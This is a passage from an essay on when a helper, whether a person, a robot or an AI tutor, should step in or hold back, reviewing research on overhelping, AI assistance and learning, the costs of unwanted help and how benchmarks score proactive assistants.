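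Real users seem to value doing things themselves. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot for three weeks, either controlling it manually or letting it work by itself. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. A reward based only on results and effort would have favoured the option they liked less.

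A shared reward can represent most of what someone means by wanting to do a task alone, but only if the designer includes that preference. Learning who has that preference is harder, because someone who is too embarrassed to ask for help may behave the same way.

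## When struggling is worth more than being helped

Someone can be better off struggling even if they would gladly accept help. The person at the bookshelf may have a second shelf to build tomorrow, and whatever they work out about the panels tonight will make that one easier. A helper who fits the panel for them may leave tomorrow's shelf as hard as tonight's. The argument for holding back in such cases has three premises:

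1. Effort now builds skill or persistence that the person will use later.
2. Help would remove that effort.
3. The later gain is worth more than the delay now.

### When help leaves people less able

*Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (Avorn and Langer, 1982) randomly divided 72 nursing-home residents, with an average age of 78, into three groups. Two groups had four training sessions with a simple jigsaw puzzle. Staff gave one of these groups extensive help and the other encouragement but very little help. The third group had no training. When everyone tried the puzzle again afterwards, the encouraged residents completed more of it than they had at the start. The helped residents were the slowest, and they completed less than they had before and less than the residents who had no training.

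The helped residents did worse than the untrained ones, so the help itself seems to have done some harm beyond taking away practice. They also found the puzzle harder than the encouraged residents did and tended to be less confident. Avorn and Langer warn that overly intrusive help can cause learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they no longer believe their efforts make a difference. The groups were small, though, and most of the differences only just reached statistical significance. The encouraged residents got both practice and praise, so the experiment can't show which of the two did them good.

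Children also seem to persist less after an adult takes over (Leonard et al., 2021). Mackey, one of the researchers, advises parents not to step in until the child asks, according to LA School Report. When her own daughter is working on a puzzle, Mackey makes a show of reading or washing dishes, so that her daughter will be slower to ask for help and may keep trying longer.

These findings are about heavy-handed help, but lighter help can have the opposite effect. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to put everything together and then asked the child to do the same, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

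### Practising with AI

AI models make it easy to skip the effort, and several recent trials have measured what happens when people then have to manage without them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments in which some participants could consult GPT-5 while they practised and the rest could not. In the two experiments on fractions, the AI already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

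| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem is a reasonable sign of giving up. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers tested people before they had access to the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

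How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like people who never had the AI. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions.

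Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

A longer school trial also found that students did worse once the AI was gone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted Generative AI Harms High School Math Learning*, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a version that had safeguards to protect learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026)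 reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the textbook group during practice, but 17 percent worse in an exam without it. The safeguards removed most of this harm. The trial is good evidence against handing out answers, but it doesn't show that students learn more with no help at all.

### When struggling alone teaches less

Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Koedinger and Aleven used the term in a 2007 review of experiments with tutoring programs and concluded that nobody yet knew how to find the right balance. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a core challenge in education.

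Withholding help can leave people struggling for a long time without learning much. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people practising algebra or statistics to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got none. People who got human tutors' hints didn't learn significantly more than those who got none, or significantly less than those who got ChatGPT's. So help can increase learning, as long as it leaves people something to do.

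Waiting for a request doesn't solve the problem, because people who need help often don't ask for it. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, 117 adults practised calculus on paper for 35 minutes with an AI tutor. One version could read only what they typed. Another could also see their paper through a phone camera when they asked something, and a third could see the paper continuously and step in unasked. Afterwards, 23 people described asking for help as work in itself, and 20 wished the tutor would step in without being asked. One said they "wouldn't even know how" to phrase a useful question. Five people with the third version never wrote to the tutor but still received help, which they would not have had under Mackey's rule.

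The unsolicited help had no detectable effect on learning. On a nine-question test without AI, average scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6. After adjusting for earlier scores, people whose tutor could step in scored 4.9, compared with 4.2 and 4.7 for the other two groups, but these differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about a point. Everyone had some kind of tutor, so the study can't show how much they would have learned alone.

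Beginners may have gained more from the tutor that stepped in. Among people who had scored one point on the first test, those with that tutor did about a point better than those whose tutor could see the paper but waited to be asked. Among those who had scored six, the gap was only 0.2 points. The researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and treat it as an idea for a larger study. It would make sense, though, since someone who doesn't know the chain rule is unlikely to discover it in half an hour.

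### How many later occasions it takes

Whether the later gain outweighs the delay depends on how often the person will use what they learn. Suppose helping with the panel saves ten minutes now, while solving the problem alone saves four minutes on each later occasion. Measured in time alone, holding back is better when:

Chance of solving it alone × minutes saved per occasion × number of later occasions > minutes lost now

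If the person is certain to succeed, each later occasion saves four minutes, so holding back more than makes up for the lost ten minutes by the third. If they have an even chance, each later occasion saves two minutes on average, so holding back only makes up for the loss by the fifth and saves time overall from the sixth. Someone with a bookcase full of similar panels could reach the sixth occasion in an evening, while someone who builds one shelf every four years would need 24 years.

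The four minutes should include only time saved by what the person wouldn't have learned from being helped. If watching the helper fit the panel would save three minutes each time, working it out alone saves only one more. Even if the person were certain to succeed, holding back would then save time overall only from the eleventh occasion. In the nursing home, by contrast, help left residents worse at the puzzle, so holding back also avoided that loss.

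The calculation also counts the ten minutes as the only loss from failure. Someone who fails for an hour and decides they are hopeless with furniture has lost much more. And losing ten minutes matters more when guests are about to arrive.

### Telling whether a struggle is productive

A helper can better judge the chance of success by watching what changes between failed tries than by counting them. For example, there are four ways to try fitting a plain rectangular panel into its slot. Someone who has tried three of them has only one left and is about to succeed, so the helper should keep quiet. But if the person has pushed the panel in the same way three times, harder each time, they have three ways left to try and learned nothing from the last two attempts.

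The helper should also consider whether the person could find the answer at all. A person can't find a screw that the factory forgot to pack. If the instructions have a misprint, struggling will mainly teach the person not to trust the instructions, and the helper can tell them that in one sentence.

The tutor in the handwriting study used rules of this kind. At regular intervals, it compared the latest view of the paper with earlier ones and chose one of three actions:

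- **Wait**, which was the default. It waited if the writing was still progressing, if the person hadn't had time to use the last piece of help, or if the page was blank.
- **Point out an error**, if there was a clear mistake with serious consequences. One look at the page could be enough.
- **Help with the next step**, if a valid approach had stalled at the same point for some time.

The tutor didn't treat a pause as a sign of being stuck. It checked the paper 5,047 times across 40 people and chose to wait 96 percent of the time. Of its 167 messages, 157 pointed out errors and only ten helped someone who had stalled. It may have missed some people who were stuck but hadn't made a mistake, since 28 of the 117 participants said afterwards that they would still feel lost or unable to start without a tutor.

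AI models without such rules tend to step in much sooner. Teo and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.2, watch a simulated student work through 1,500 problems in mathematics, programming and brain teasers. The models saw the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could interrupt once. They interrupted 90 percent of the time, on average after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98 percent of the problems that the student would have solved alone.

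The models behaved quite differently when they could see a student's full reasoning and the result, interrupting in fewer than 3 percent of the cases that the student got right. So they could leave a successful student alone, but without the result they didn't wait to find out who would succeed. A helper at the bookshelf can't know the result in advance, and watching one more try is often the easiest way to predict it better.

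In a comparison on 30 brain teasers, human teachers interrupted the student less often than language models did (74 percent of the time versus 94 percent) and later (on average about three quarters of the way through, versus about a quarter). But the student was also a language model, so we can't tell from this experiment how either approach would affect a real person's patience or confidence.

### Hints, encouragement and partial help

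A helper can often shorten a struggle without ending it. Saying "Have a look at which side the holes are on" shows the person where to look and leaves them to work out the rest. Suppose that with this hint, the person takes four minutes longer than with full help and has a 70 percent chance of learning how the panels fit. The table shows the average minutes gained or lost compared with full help, assuming as before that learning saves four minutes each time and full help teaches nothing.

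| Later occasions | Hint | Alone, even chance of success | Alone, certain of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −8 | −6 |
| 3 | 4.4 | −4 | 2 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | 30 |

With these made-up numbers, a hint is better than full help once the person needs the skill a second time, and always better than saying nothing to someone who has an even chance of succeeding alone. Saying nothing is best only if the person is sure to succeed and will use the skill at least six times. A hint is therefore a sensible default for someone who is learning, especially when the helper can't tell how close they are to succeeding.

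A hint is worth this much only if it stops short of the answer. Teo and colleagues sorted the messages from the brain teasers and found that the models revealed the full solution in 14 percent of their messages, compared with 5 percent for people. The models came close to revealing it in another 45 percent, compared with 30 percent for people. Human teachers sometimes just confirmed that the student was on the right track, which the models never did. That confirmation gives away almost nothing, and it may be all the student needs to keep going.

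Partial help works best on the parts of a task that the person isn't trying to learn. Someone working out which way a panel goes learns nothing from having to hold up the frame at the same time, so steadying it for them saves effort without giving away the answer. But if they are practising how to assemble a frame alone, the same help would take away what they are practising.

People disagree about how much they want a helper to do. In the handwriting study, 16 people wanted to carry out the steps themselves, while 21 wanted the tutor to give more concrete steps. One participant wanted the tutor to "only point out mistakes unprompted", not the next step. With the bookshelf, that would mean mentioning that a panel is backwards but not saying where the next one goes.

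The person can also decide how much help to take. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes instrumental help-seeking, which means asking for the least help needed to carry on, from executive help-seeking, which means handing over the task. The benefits of encouraging people to ask for less are uncertain. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a program that guides learners towards asking an AI for specific help. Its users improved by 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 1.2 for the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. Some users thought the program had made them learn properly, and one said that with ChatGPT they would have "just pasted the whole code".

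### Teaching someone who didn't ask to learn

An assistant that withholds help to teach someone can be paternalistic. The calculus students had signed up for tutoring, but most people assembling a flat-pack bookshelf haven't. If the person asks, "Which way does this go?" and a robot replies, "Which way do you think it goes?", the robot is overriding the person's wishes for their own good, and they will probably stop using it.

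Liu and colleagues would partly defend the robot. They compare current AI systems with a good mentor, who sometimes declines to help because the student is learning only to rely on the mentor. They want designers to aim to improve what people can do without AI as well as with it. People may also underestimate what they lose by accepting help, since each answer does them almost no harm and the loss shows up only later. If so, their request for help is less informed than it looks, and even a soft paternalist might want to interfere.

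However, a soft paternalist would stop interfering once the person knew the facts. The robot can say, "I can tell you, but you've nearly got it, and the other five go in the same way." If the person still wants the answer, the robot should give it. They know better than the robot how many shelves they will ever build, how tired they are and whether they care about being good at this. Those facts largely determine whether the later gain is worth the delay, so a robot that overrules the person is probably deciding with worse information.

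Holding back from someone who hasn't asked is easier to justify, because it leaves them free to ask. That justification weakens if the helper makes asking harder, as Mackey does by looking busy. A parent can reasonably do that with a young child, whose education is partly the parent's job, but an adult who already finds asking embarrassing may give up.

Nursing-home staff are in a harder position because residents haven't signed up to practice dressing themselves, and some would probably accept help with every button. But a resident who loses the ability to dress may also be less free to refuse help later. It's probably best for staff to do what worked for the jigsaw, which is to stay close, encourage the resident and help very little, as long as they help more when asked.

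## What unwanted help costs and how the cost is measured

Losing a skill takes weeks or months to matter, but most other harms of unwanted help affect the person within minutes. The decision rule combines them all into one number, the utility of acting when the person doesn't want help. In the bookshelf example, that number was a guess of 0, on a scale where leaving a contented builder alone scored 1. To improve on the guess, a designer has to know what the person loses and how to measure the loss.

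### What the person loses

| Cost | At the bookshelf | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Time and attention | The person answers the helper, then has to remember which way they had the panel | A helper who speaks in the middle of a step |
| Undoing wrong help | They unscrew a panel the helper fitted backwards | Glue |
| Sense of competence | They start to think they are hopeless with furniture | Caring about being good at it |
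| Looking incapable | A friend on the sofa watches the helper take over | More friends on the sofa |
| Obligation | They feel they owe the helper an evening | A helper who went to a lot of trouble |
| Lost control | The shelf goes up the helper's way | A helper who ignored a "no" |

The loss of attention is easy to underestimate because much of it comes after the helper has stopped talking. Someone on their third try at fitting a panel may be keeping several things in mind, such as which edge has the veneer and where they put the short screws. Saying "No thanks" takes two seconds, but finding their place again might take half a minute. The same offer would disrupt them less just after they had put the panel down.

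Ramnauth and colleagues sort the costs of being helped into four types: damage to how others see the person, damage to how the person sees themselves, worry about the effort or debt involved, and the lost chance to improve. Their list leaves out the time the help takes and the work of undoing it. They expect a robot to cause less embarrassment than a human helper, and possibly less sense of debt. The claim about debt seems right, since few people feel they owe a robot a favor, but the claim about embarrassment is less obvious if a friend is watching the robot help.

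Offering help has only some of these costs. If the person declines, there is nothing to undo, but they may still hear the offer as a comment on their ability. The costs also overlap. When someone complains that the helper took over and made them feel useless, both complaints may describe the same moment, and a designer who adds them up would count it twice.

### When help threatens self-esteem

In an influential 1982 review, Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna explained people's reactions to help by what the help implies about the recipient. Help can suggest both that somebody cares and that the recipient can't cope. If the suggestion of care is stronger, people tend to accept the help and think well of the helper. If the suggestion that they can't cope is stronger, they tend to feel worse about themselves, resent the helper and try harder to manage alone.

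Parece, Ullman and Schulz (2025), in *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring*, list conditions under which help is more likely to hurt: the person has no chance to repay it, it clashes with how they see themselves, they can't blame the difficulty on something external, or the helper is similar enough to them to invite comparison. For someone struggling to build a shelf, the last condition makes a flatmate who built the same one last week a riskier helper than a professional carpenter. Saying "These instructions are terrible" may soften the blow because it gives the person something else to blame.

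In *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient*, Fisher and Nadler tested the point about comparison directly by varying whether participants received aid and whether the possible donor was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered participants' self-esteem and self-confidence in that situation, while aid from a dissimilar person raised their self-esteem.

In a second experiment by the same pair, reported in *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, people who received aid from a donor with plenty of resources saw themselves less positively than people who had an equally rich potential donor but got nothing. The recipients also tended to do more to help themselves afterwards, so measuring effort alone would have made the aid look like a success.

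Researchers disagree somewhat about whom help hurts most. Parece and colleagues cite several studies in which help backfired more with people of high self-esteem, presumably because it contradicted their good opinion of themselves. But *Caregiving from the recipient's perspective* (Newsom and Schulz, 1998) found that lower self-esteem was one predictor of negative reactions to help. The study covered 276 physically disabled people, aged 77 on average, who had help from their spouses. Nearly 40 percent reported some emotional distress at the help they received.

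The two findings may both be right. A confident student who is annoyed by a hint in a laboratory can go home, but someone who needs help getting dressed every morning can't avoid it, and if they already doubt themselves, the help may confirm the doubt each time. The distress could also have come first and lowered their self-esteem. Either way, 40 percent is a high figure for help that many of these people presumably needed, and it is a reason not to assume that help is harmless when someone needs it.

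### Help that assumes the person can't cope

A helper can also do harm by giving what Schneider et al. (1996), in *Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help*, call assumptive help, which is unsolicited help given without any evidence that the recipient needs it. They predicted that Black students who received such help from a White student would have lower self-esteem than Black students who received none, and that the help would affect Black recipients more than White ones. Both predictions held on their measure of how competent the students felt.

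The same hint, in the same words, could harm a Black student more than a White student, because the Black student has more reason to wonder whether the helper would have given it to anyone. In the bookshelf example, stepping in after three failed tries isn't assumptive in this sense, because the failures are at least some evidence of need. It would be assumptive to offer a woman help before she has opened the box, just because she is a woman.

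Children aged six or seven in a study by Parece and colleagues expected unsolicited help to upset experts more than novices. The researchers told 30 children stories about a child who was struggling with a task and got help without asking. The struggling child was an expert at the task in half of the stories and a novice in the other half. The children rated how upset the child would be from 0 (not upset) to 3 (very upset), with averages of 0.9 for experts and 0.5 for novices. Another 30 children, aged four or five, gave average ratings of 1.5 and 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance. These younger children did expect more upset when they had judged the recipient to be the more competent of the two, but the researchers excluded nearly a third of the children they recruited in this age group, mostly for failing practice questions.

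A six-year-old can understand why an expert might mind being helped, but the researchers didn't test whether that would stop the child from helping. *The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) reviews evidence that receiving help can make children feel worse about their abilities, including a study in which an experimenter gave unsolicited help to girls aged 6 to 11.

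### Unwanted help at work

Workplaces are a good setting for this research because colleagues often help one another unasked and can't easily walk away. In *Receiving instrumental support at work*, Deelstra and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment with 48 temporary administrative workers, measuring their feelings about themselves, their feelings about the interaction, and their bodily reactions. Imposed support generally produced negative reactions, but its effect was neutral when a worker had a problem they couldn't solve.

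This result is a problem for the view that need justifies stepping in. The workers with an unsolvable problem had the most to gain from help, yet on balance it left them neither better nor worse off. Perhaps their relief at getting past the problem and their irritation at having help forced on them cancelled out. The result suggests that the decision rule should assign at least two utilities to unwanted help, since it is nearly harmless to someone looking for a screw the factory forgot to pack but harmful to someone who would have found the right angle on the next try.

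The harm from unwanted help may last beyond the workday. *When help is not wanted* proposes that such help frustrates people's needs for autonomy and competence, so that they brood more after work and find it harder to switch off. Its survey data fit that account. But the survey was cross-sectional, measuring each person only once, so the link could also arise because people who brood every evening remember more of the day's help as unwanted.

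Nurses' reports have the same weakness. Spector's *When Helping Is Not Helping* describes a study by Gray's team that asked 496 nurses how often they received unhelpful help, including critical remarks, bad advice and help they didn't want. Nurses who received a lot of it were more likely to feel overloaded, burned out and frustrated, but an overloaded ward could cause both the burnout and the bad advice.

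### Support the person doesn't notice

If help hurts because of what it implies, help that the person never notices should hurt less. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) tested this with daily diaries from couples in which one partner was about to take the New York bar examination. They counted support as invisible when the partner reported giving it on a day the examinee reported receiving none. Examinees seemed to cope better when support was invisible than when they noticed it.

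The diaries don't show whether visible support worsened the examinees' moods or bad moods prompted the visible support. A partner may help quietly on ordinary days and openly when the examinee is in tears. Visible support would then coincide with bad moods even if it always helped.

In *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006) used diaries from 68 law graduates and their partners in the month before the examination. They separated practical help from emotional support, which earlier work had found to have costs as well as benefits. When partners reported giving practical help, it tended to benefit the examinees. Practical help such as cooking dinner doesn't imply any judgment of how well the examinee knows the law.

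Maisel and Gable (2009) cast doubt on whether support has to be invisible to help. They collected daily reports from 67 couples who lived together. Visible and invisible support were both associated with less sadness and anxiety and with a better relationship, but only when the support was responsive, meaning roughly that it fitted what the person needed and showed that the partner understood. A helper who sees that the person wants the frame held can probably hold it openly.

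Secret help can also do harm that people can't record in a diary, because they don't know they were helped. If a robot quietly widens the slot, the person isn't embarrassed, but might be furious to find out.

### When helpers expect too little gratitude

People can also be too cautious about helping. Dungan, Munguia Gomez and Epley (2022), in *Too Reluctant to Reach Out*, found that people hold back too much from expressing support to someone having a hard time. In their first study, 100 adults were more likely to express support if they expected the recipient to take it well. The next two studies tested whether such expectations were accurate. In one, 120 students wrote supportive messages to people they knew, and in the other, 50 pairs of adults who had just met talked in person. In both studies, the supporters underestimated how positively the recipients would respond.

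In Epley et al. (2023), senders underestimated how warm, well put and welcome their written messages were by 0.36 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Their largest error was overestimating how awkward the recipient would feel, by 0.71 standard deviations.

The likely reason is that givers and receivers pay attention to different things. In the fourth study, 300 people imagined either giving or receiving support. Competence, such as finding the right words, was the first concern for 76 percent of the givers but only 25 percent of the receivers. The other receivers thought first about warmth.

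None of this contradicts Deelstra and colleagues, because someone can offer kind words without taking the panel out of the other person's hands. The supporters in these studies also had good grounds for thinking that the other person was in difficulty. In *People systematically underestimate how positively recipients will respond to social support* (Manis, 2022), the strangers who received support had first described a problem they were facing, which the supporter then read. So the studies are good evidence that "That looks maddening, how's it going?" is less unwelcome than the helper fears, but they provide no evidence about fitting the panel for someone.

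Asking helpers how they think the person would feel is an easy but unreliable way to set the utility. Helpers are too pessimistic about how people will feel when encouraged, and there is no reason to suppose that they guess more accurately about practical help, though they may err in either direction.

### Questionnaires

Most of these findings come from asking people how they felt, which is probably the only way to tell hurt pride from a sense of debt. A questionnaire can cover every cost in the table, but the answers can be inaccurate for reasons that have little to do with the help.

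How people rate help can depend on when they are asked. Epley and colleagues note that people may appreciate help more while they are getting it than after they have reached their goal. For example, someone assembling a bookshelf might rate the helper 8 out of 10 while fitting a panel and 5 out of 10 over dinner. Asking during the task avoids the problem of fading memory, but it interrupts the person again.

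The available answers also affect what a study can find. Parece and colleagues gave children a scale from "not upset" to "very upset", so no child could say that the recipient would be pleased. This was fine for comparing experts with novices, but a designer who used such a scale to measure the average effect of unsolicited help could find harm but no benefit.

People also give kinder ratings out of politeness, especially if the helper will see the form. Nobody can say whether a two-point drop in self-rated competence is worse than losing five minutes unless the person who gave the rating also compares the two.

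### Heart rate

Heart rate and other physiological measures can register irritation that a person politely hides from a helper. They also track changes from second to second without interrupting the person to ask questions. But they show only that the person is physiologically aroused, which could result from anger, surprise, effort or physical activity such as carrying a bookshelf.

The cost of unwanted help can be hard to detect even in controlled conditions. In a thesis, *Does choice moderate the effects of received social support on cardiovascular reactivity?*, 118 people gave a speech, some with support during the task and some without. Blood pressure and other heart measures rose more in those who received support, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The researcher also led some participants to feel that they had chosen whether to have support, which made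 no detectable difference. That is surprising if the main trouble with unwanted help is a loss of control. But the measures may have been too crude to detect an effect, or being led to feel that one has chosen may not be the same as choosing.

Everyone in that experiment was doing much the same physical activity. If someone were assembling a bookshelf, lifting a side panel would probably hide any effect of the helper's remark.

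### Time to resume, and errors

Researchers who study interruptions often measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's next action on the original task. They can measure it from video without questioning anyone. If the helper stops talking at 7:04:10 and the person next turns the panel at 7:04:40, the lag is 30 seconds.

The lag before someone resumes work doesn't reflect what happens afterwards. They may pick up the panel immediately and stare at it, or go back to work so annoyed that they rush. Timing the whole step gives a fuller picture. A designer could have the assistant toss a coin each time it is about to speak and stay silent on tails, then compare how long people take to finish the step with and without the interruption. That comparison includes the conversation, the lag, slower work afterwards and any time the help saved, but not how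 hard the person had to concentrate to catch up.

Counting errors can reveal harm from an interruption that timing the task would miss. Someone assembling a shelf may lose their place, skip a screw, and not notice until the shelf wobbles. But errors are rare, so researchers need a lot of data to detect a change. Suppose people make a mistake in 2 percent of steps, and an interruption doubles that to 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 1,100 steps with an interruption and as many without.

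To identify which help was unwanted, the researcher has to find out what the person would have said beforehand, because time and error counts don't show this. One way is to ask people, before they open the box, what they would want if they got stuck, then check whether the assistant's help matched. But people change their minds partway through, and some will want help half an hour in that they had ruled out at the start.

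### Acceptance and dismissal

The easiest measure to collect is how often people accept help, because software records every click on "yes" and "no thanks". *See, Foresee, Act* describes an earlier project on proactive software that studied which interventions people accept and reject. However, a person's choice to accept or dismiss an offer may not show whether they wanted the help.

People accept useless help out of politeness, and they wave away useful help when they are busy. Suppose an assistant makes 100 offers, of which 40 would be useful:

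| | Accepted | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Useful offers | 28 | 12, because the person was busy |
| Useless offers | 15, out of politeness | 45 |

The acceptance rate is 43 percent, close to the 40 percent of offers that were useful. But 15 of the 43 acceptances were for useless help, and 12 of the 57 dismissals were for help that the person could have used. An assistant that learned from these clicks would learn the wrong answer for 27 of the 100 offers. If the designer reworded the offer to make it harder to refuse, and polite acceptances of useless help doubled to 30, the acceptance rate would rise to 58 percent without making anyone better off.

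Even help that people ask for can be unhelpful. *When Help Isn't Helpful* (Pillemer, 2025) describes a study of a company that praised helping in its employee handbook. The study drew on 69 interviews and 401 diary entries, and people rated the help as unhelpful in 25 percent of the episodes in which they sought it. Software that logged only the request and the reply would have recorded those episodes as successes.

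Counting clicks also doesn't measure how disruptive each interruption was. Dismissing a message takes one second at a desk, but someone assembling a bookshelf might drop a panel to do it, and the log records the same click for both.

### Switching the assistant off

People who turn an assistant off have usually had enough of it, and politeness has little effect on their decision. Switching off also reflects annoyances too small to mention individually. But each person does it at most once, often for unrelated reasons such as privacy or a flat battery, and some people put up with a bad assistant for years because they never find the setting.

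When users switch an assistant off, every other measure is also distorted. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 dislike an assistant and dismiss 90 percent of its offers, while the other 70 dismiss 20 percent. If everyone gets the same number of offers, the overall dismissal rate is 41 percent. If the 30 then switch it off, the rate falls to 20 percent, and the designer may well mistake the drop for an improvement.

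### Paying to be left alone

A price puts every cost the person can foresee, from lost minutes to lost face, into one unit. Economists have a procedure that makes it worthwhile to name an honest price:

1. The person states the most they would pay to be free of the helper for an hour.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the price drawn is no higher than the amount stated, the person pays the price drawn and the helper stays away. If it is higher, they pay nothing and the helper stays.

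The amount a person states affects whether they pay, but not how much. Someone who would pay up to £4 for an hour without a helper gains nothing by saying £2, because if the researcher then draws a price of £3, they get a helper they would rather have paid £3 to avoid. If this person values their time at £12 an hour, £4 is equivalent to 20 minutes.

The amount people would pay to avoid unwanted help depends on what they can afford, so a rich person's annoyance will look greater than a poor person's. Offering a friend £4 to go away is also socially awkward in itself, so the method is better suited to robots. And people can't put a price on a loss they don't foresee, such as finding it harder to build a shelf next month because somebody else built this one.

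### From minutes to a utility

To put measured time into the decision rule, a designer needs to know how much time unwanted help wastes and how much wanted help saves. Suppose the helper takes the panel from someone who wanted to carry on alone, and the person then takes it out again. These are made-up averages:

| What happens | Minutes lost |
|---|---|
| The person talks to the helper | 1.0 |
| They take the panel out again | 3.0 |
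| They find their place | 0.5 |
| One time in ten, they skip a step and spend 15 minutes putting it right | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.0 |

Suppose also that fitting the panel for someone who wants help saves them 14 minutes compared with holding back. In the original utilities, that gain was 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so a minute is worth 0.7 ÷ 14 = 0.05. Losing six minutes therefore lowers utility by 0.30, and the utility of unwanted help is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the only options are acting and holding back, the helper should act when the probability that the person wants help is above 6 ÷ (6 + 14) = 0.30.

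With the original guess of 0, that threshold was 0.59. The guess was equivalent to a loss of 20 minutes, so defending it means claiming that hurt pride, obligation and lost control are together as bad as losing 14 minutes on top of the six actually lost. A designer could test this claim by asking people how long they would spend sorting screws to prevent the helper from taking over. If they would spend up to 14 minutes, six of those would account for the time they would otherwise lose, and the other eight for everything else.

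| What the designer counts | Loss in minutes | Utility of unwanted help | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| What people would give up to avoid it | 14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The original guess | 20 | 0 | 0.59 |

A designer who counts only minutes will therefore build a pushier assistant, without ever having decided to.

Timing the task can even lead to unwanted help being recorded as a benefit. If the helper fits the panel correctly and the person, thoroughly fed up, leaves it in, the shelf is up 14 minutes sooner. But someone who bought the shelf as a weekend project has lost part of what they paid for. Saving time on the task has no value for that person, so the designer has to use another measure or leave that person out of the average.

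### Costs that resist conversion

The time lost to unwanted help and the work of undoing it are easy to convert to a common unit. Lost self-esteem and feelings of obligation can be converted only if people can say what they would give up to avoid them, and many can't. Most measurements also end too early to capture a person brooding about the help that evening. Small harms may not add up linearly. For example, ten one-minute interruptions can disrupt an afternoon much more than a single ten-minute one.

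Averages are a more serious problem for help that touches on stigma. Suppose unwanted help is as bad as losing 2 minutes for nine people out of ten, and as bad as losing 40 for the tenth, who has spent years dealing with people who assume they can't cope. The average loss is 5.8 minutes. If wanted help saves 14 minutes, an assistant using that average should help when the probability that help is wanted is above 0.29. But the right threshold is 0.13 for the nine and 0.74 for the tenth, so the assistant will help most people slightly too rarely and the tenth far too often. A designer could let people set their own threshold, though this depends on their finding the setting and bothering to use it.

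Lost control is different again, because some people would object to converting it at all, at least once they have clearly refused.

A rough range is often enough for the remaining costs, because the exact figure matters only when the probability that the person wants help is close to the threshold.

### Scoring false alarms against misses

Benchmarks for assistants that help unasked have to combine false alarms and misses into a score, and the usual scores do this without mentioning what either error costs. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right. The F1 score ignores the moments when the assistant correctly kept quiet:

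F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In this example, the person wants help at 20 of 100 moments. In the last two rows, each miss counts as 14 minutes and each false alarm as either 6 or 14 minutes, as in the conversion above.

| | Eager assistant | Reserved assistant | Silent assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses | 2 | 11 | 20 |
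| Accuracy | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Minutes lost if a false alarm costs 6 | 160 | 160 | 280 |
| Minutes lost if a false alarm costs 14 | 336 | 168 | 280 |

F1 scores don't distinguish the eager assistant from the reserved one. That is right if people mind unwanted help only for the time it wastes. If they mind it as much as the screw-sorters did, the eager assistant is twice as bad as the reserved one and worse than having no assistant. In both cases, the silent assistant has higher accuracy than the eager one because people don't want help most of the time. Reporting hits, false alarms and misses separately would let readers apply their own weights.

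*See, Foresee, Act* scores an assistant in a shop by accuracy, which counts every wrong choice equally. Pestering a customer who wants to browse lowers the score as much as giving information when the assistant should have asked a question. In each of the benchmark's 509 test cases, the assistant must choose to greet the customer, ask a question, give information, recommend something or hold back. The researchers' system chose correctly in 64 percent of cases when it compared the forecast consequences of all five options, but in only 48 percent without the forecast for holding back. Having to predict what will happen if it stays silent therefore seems to help a model make better choices.

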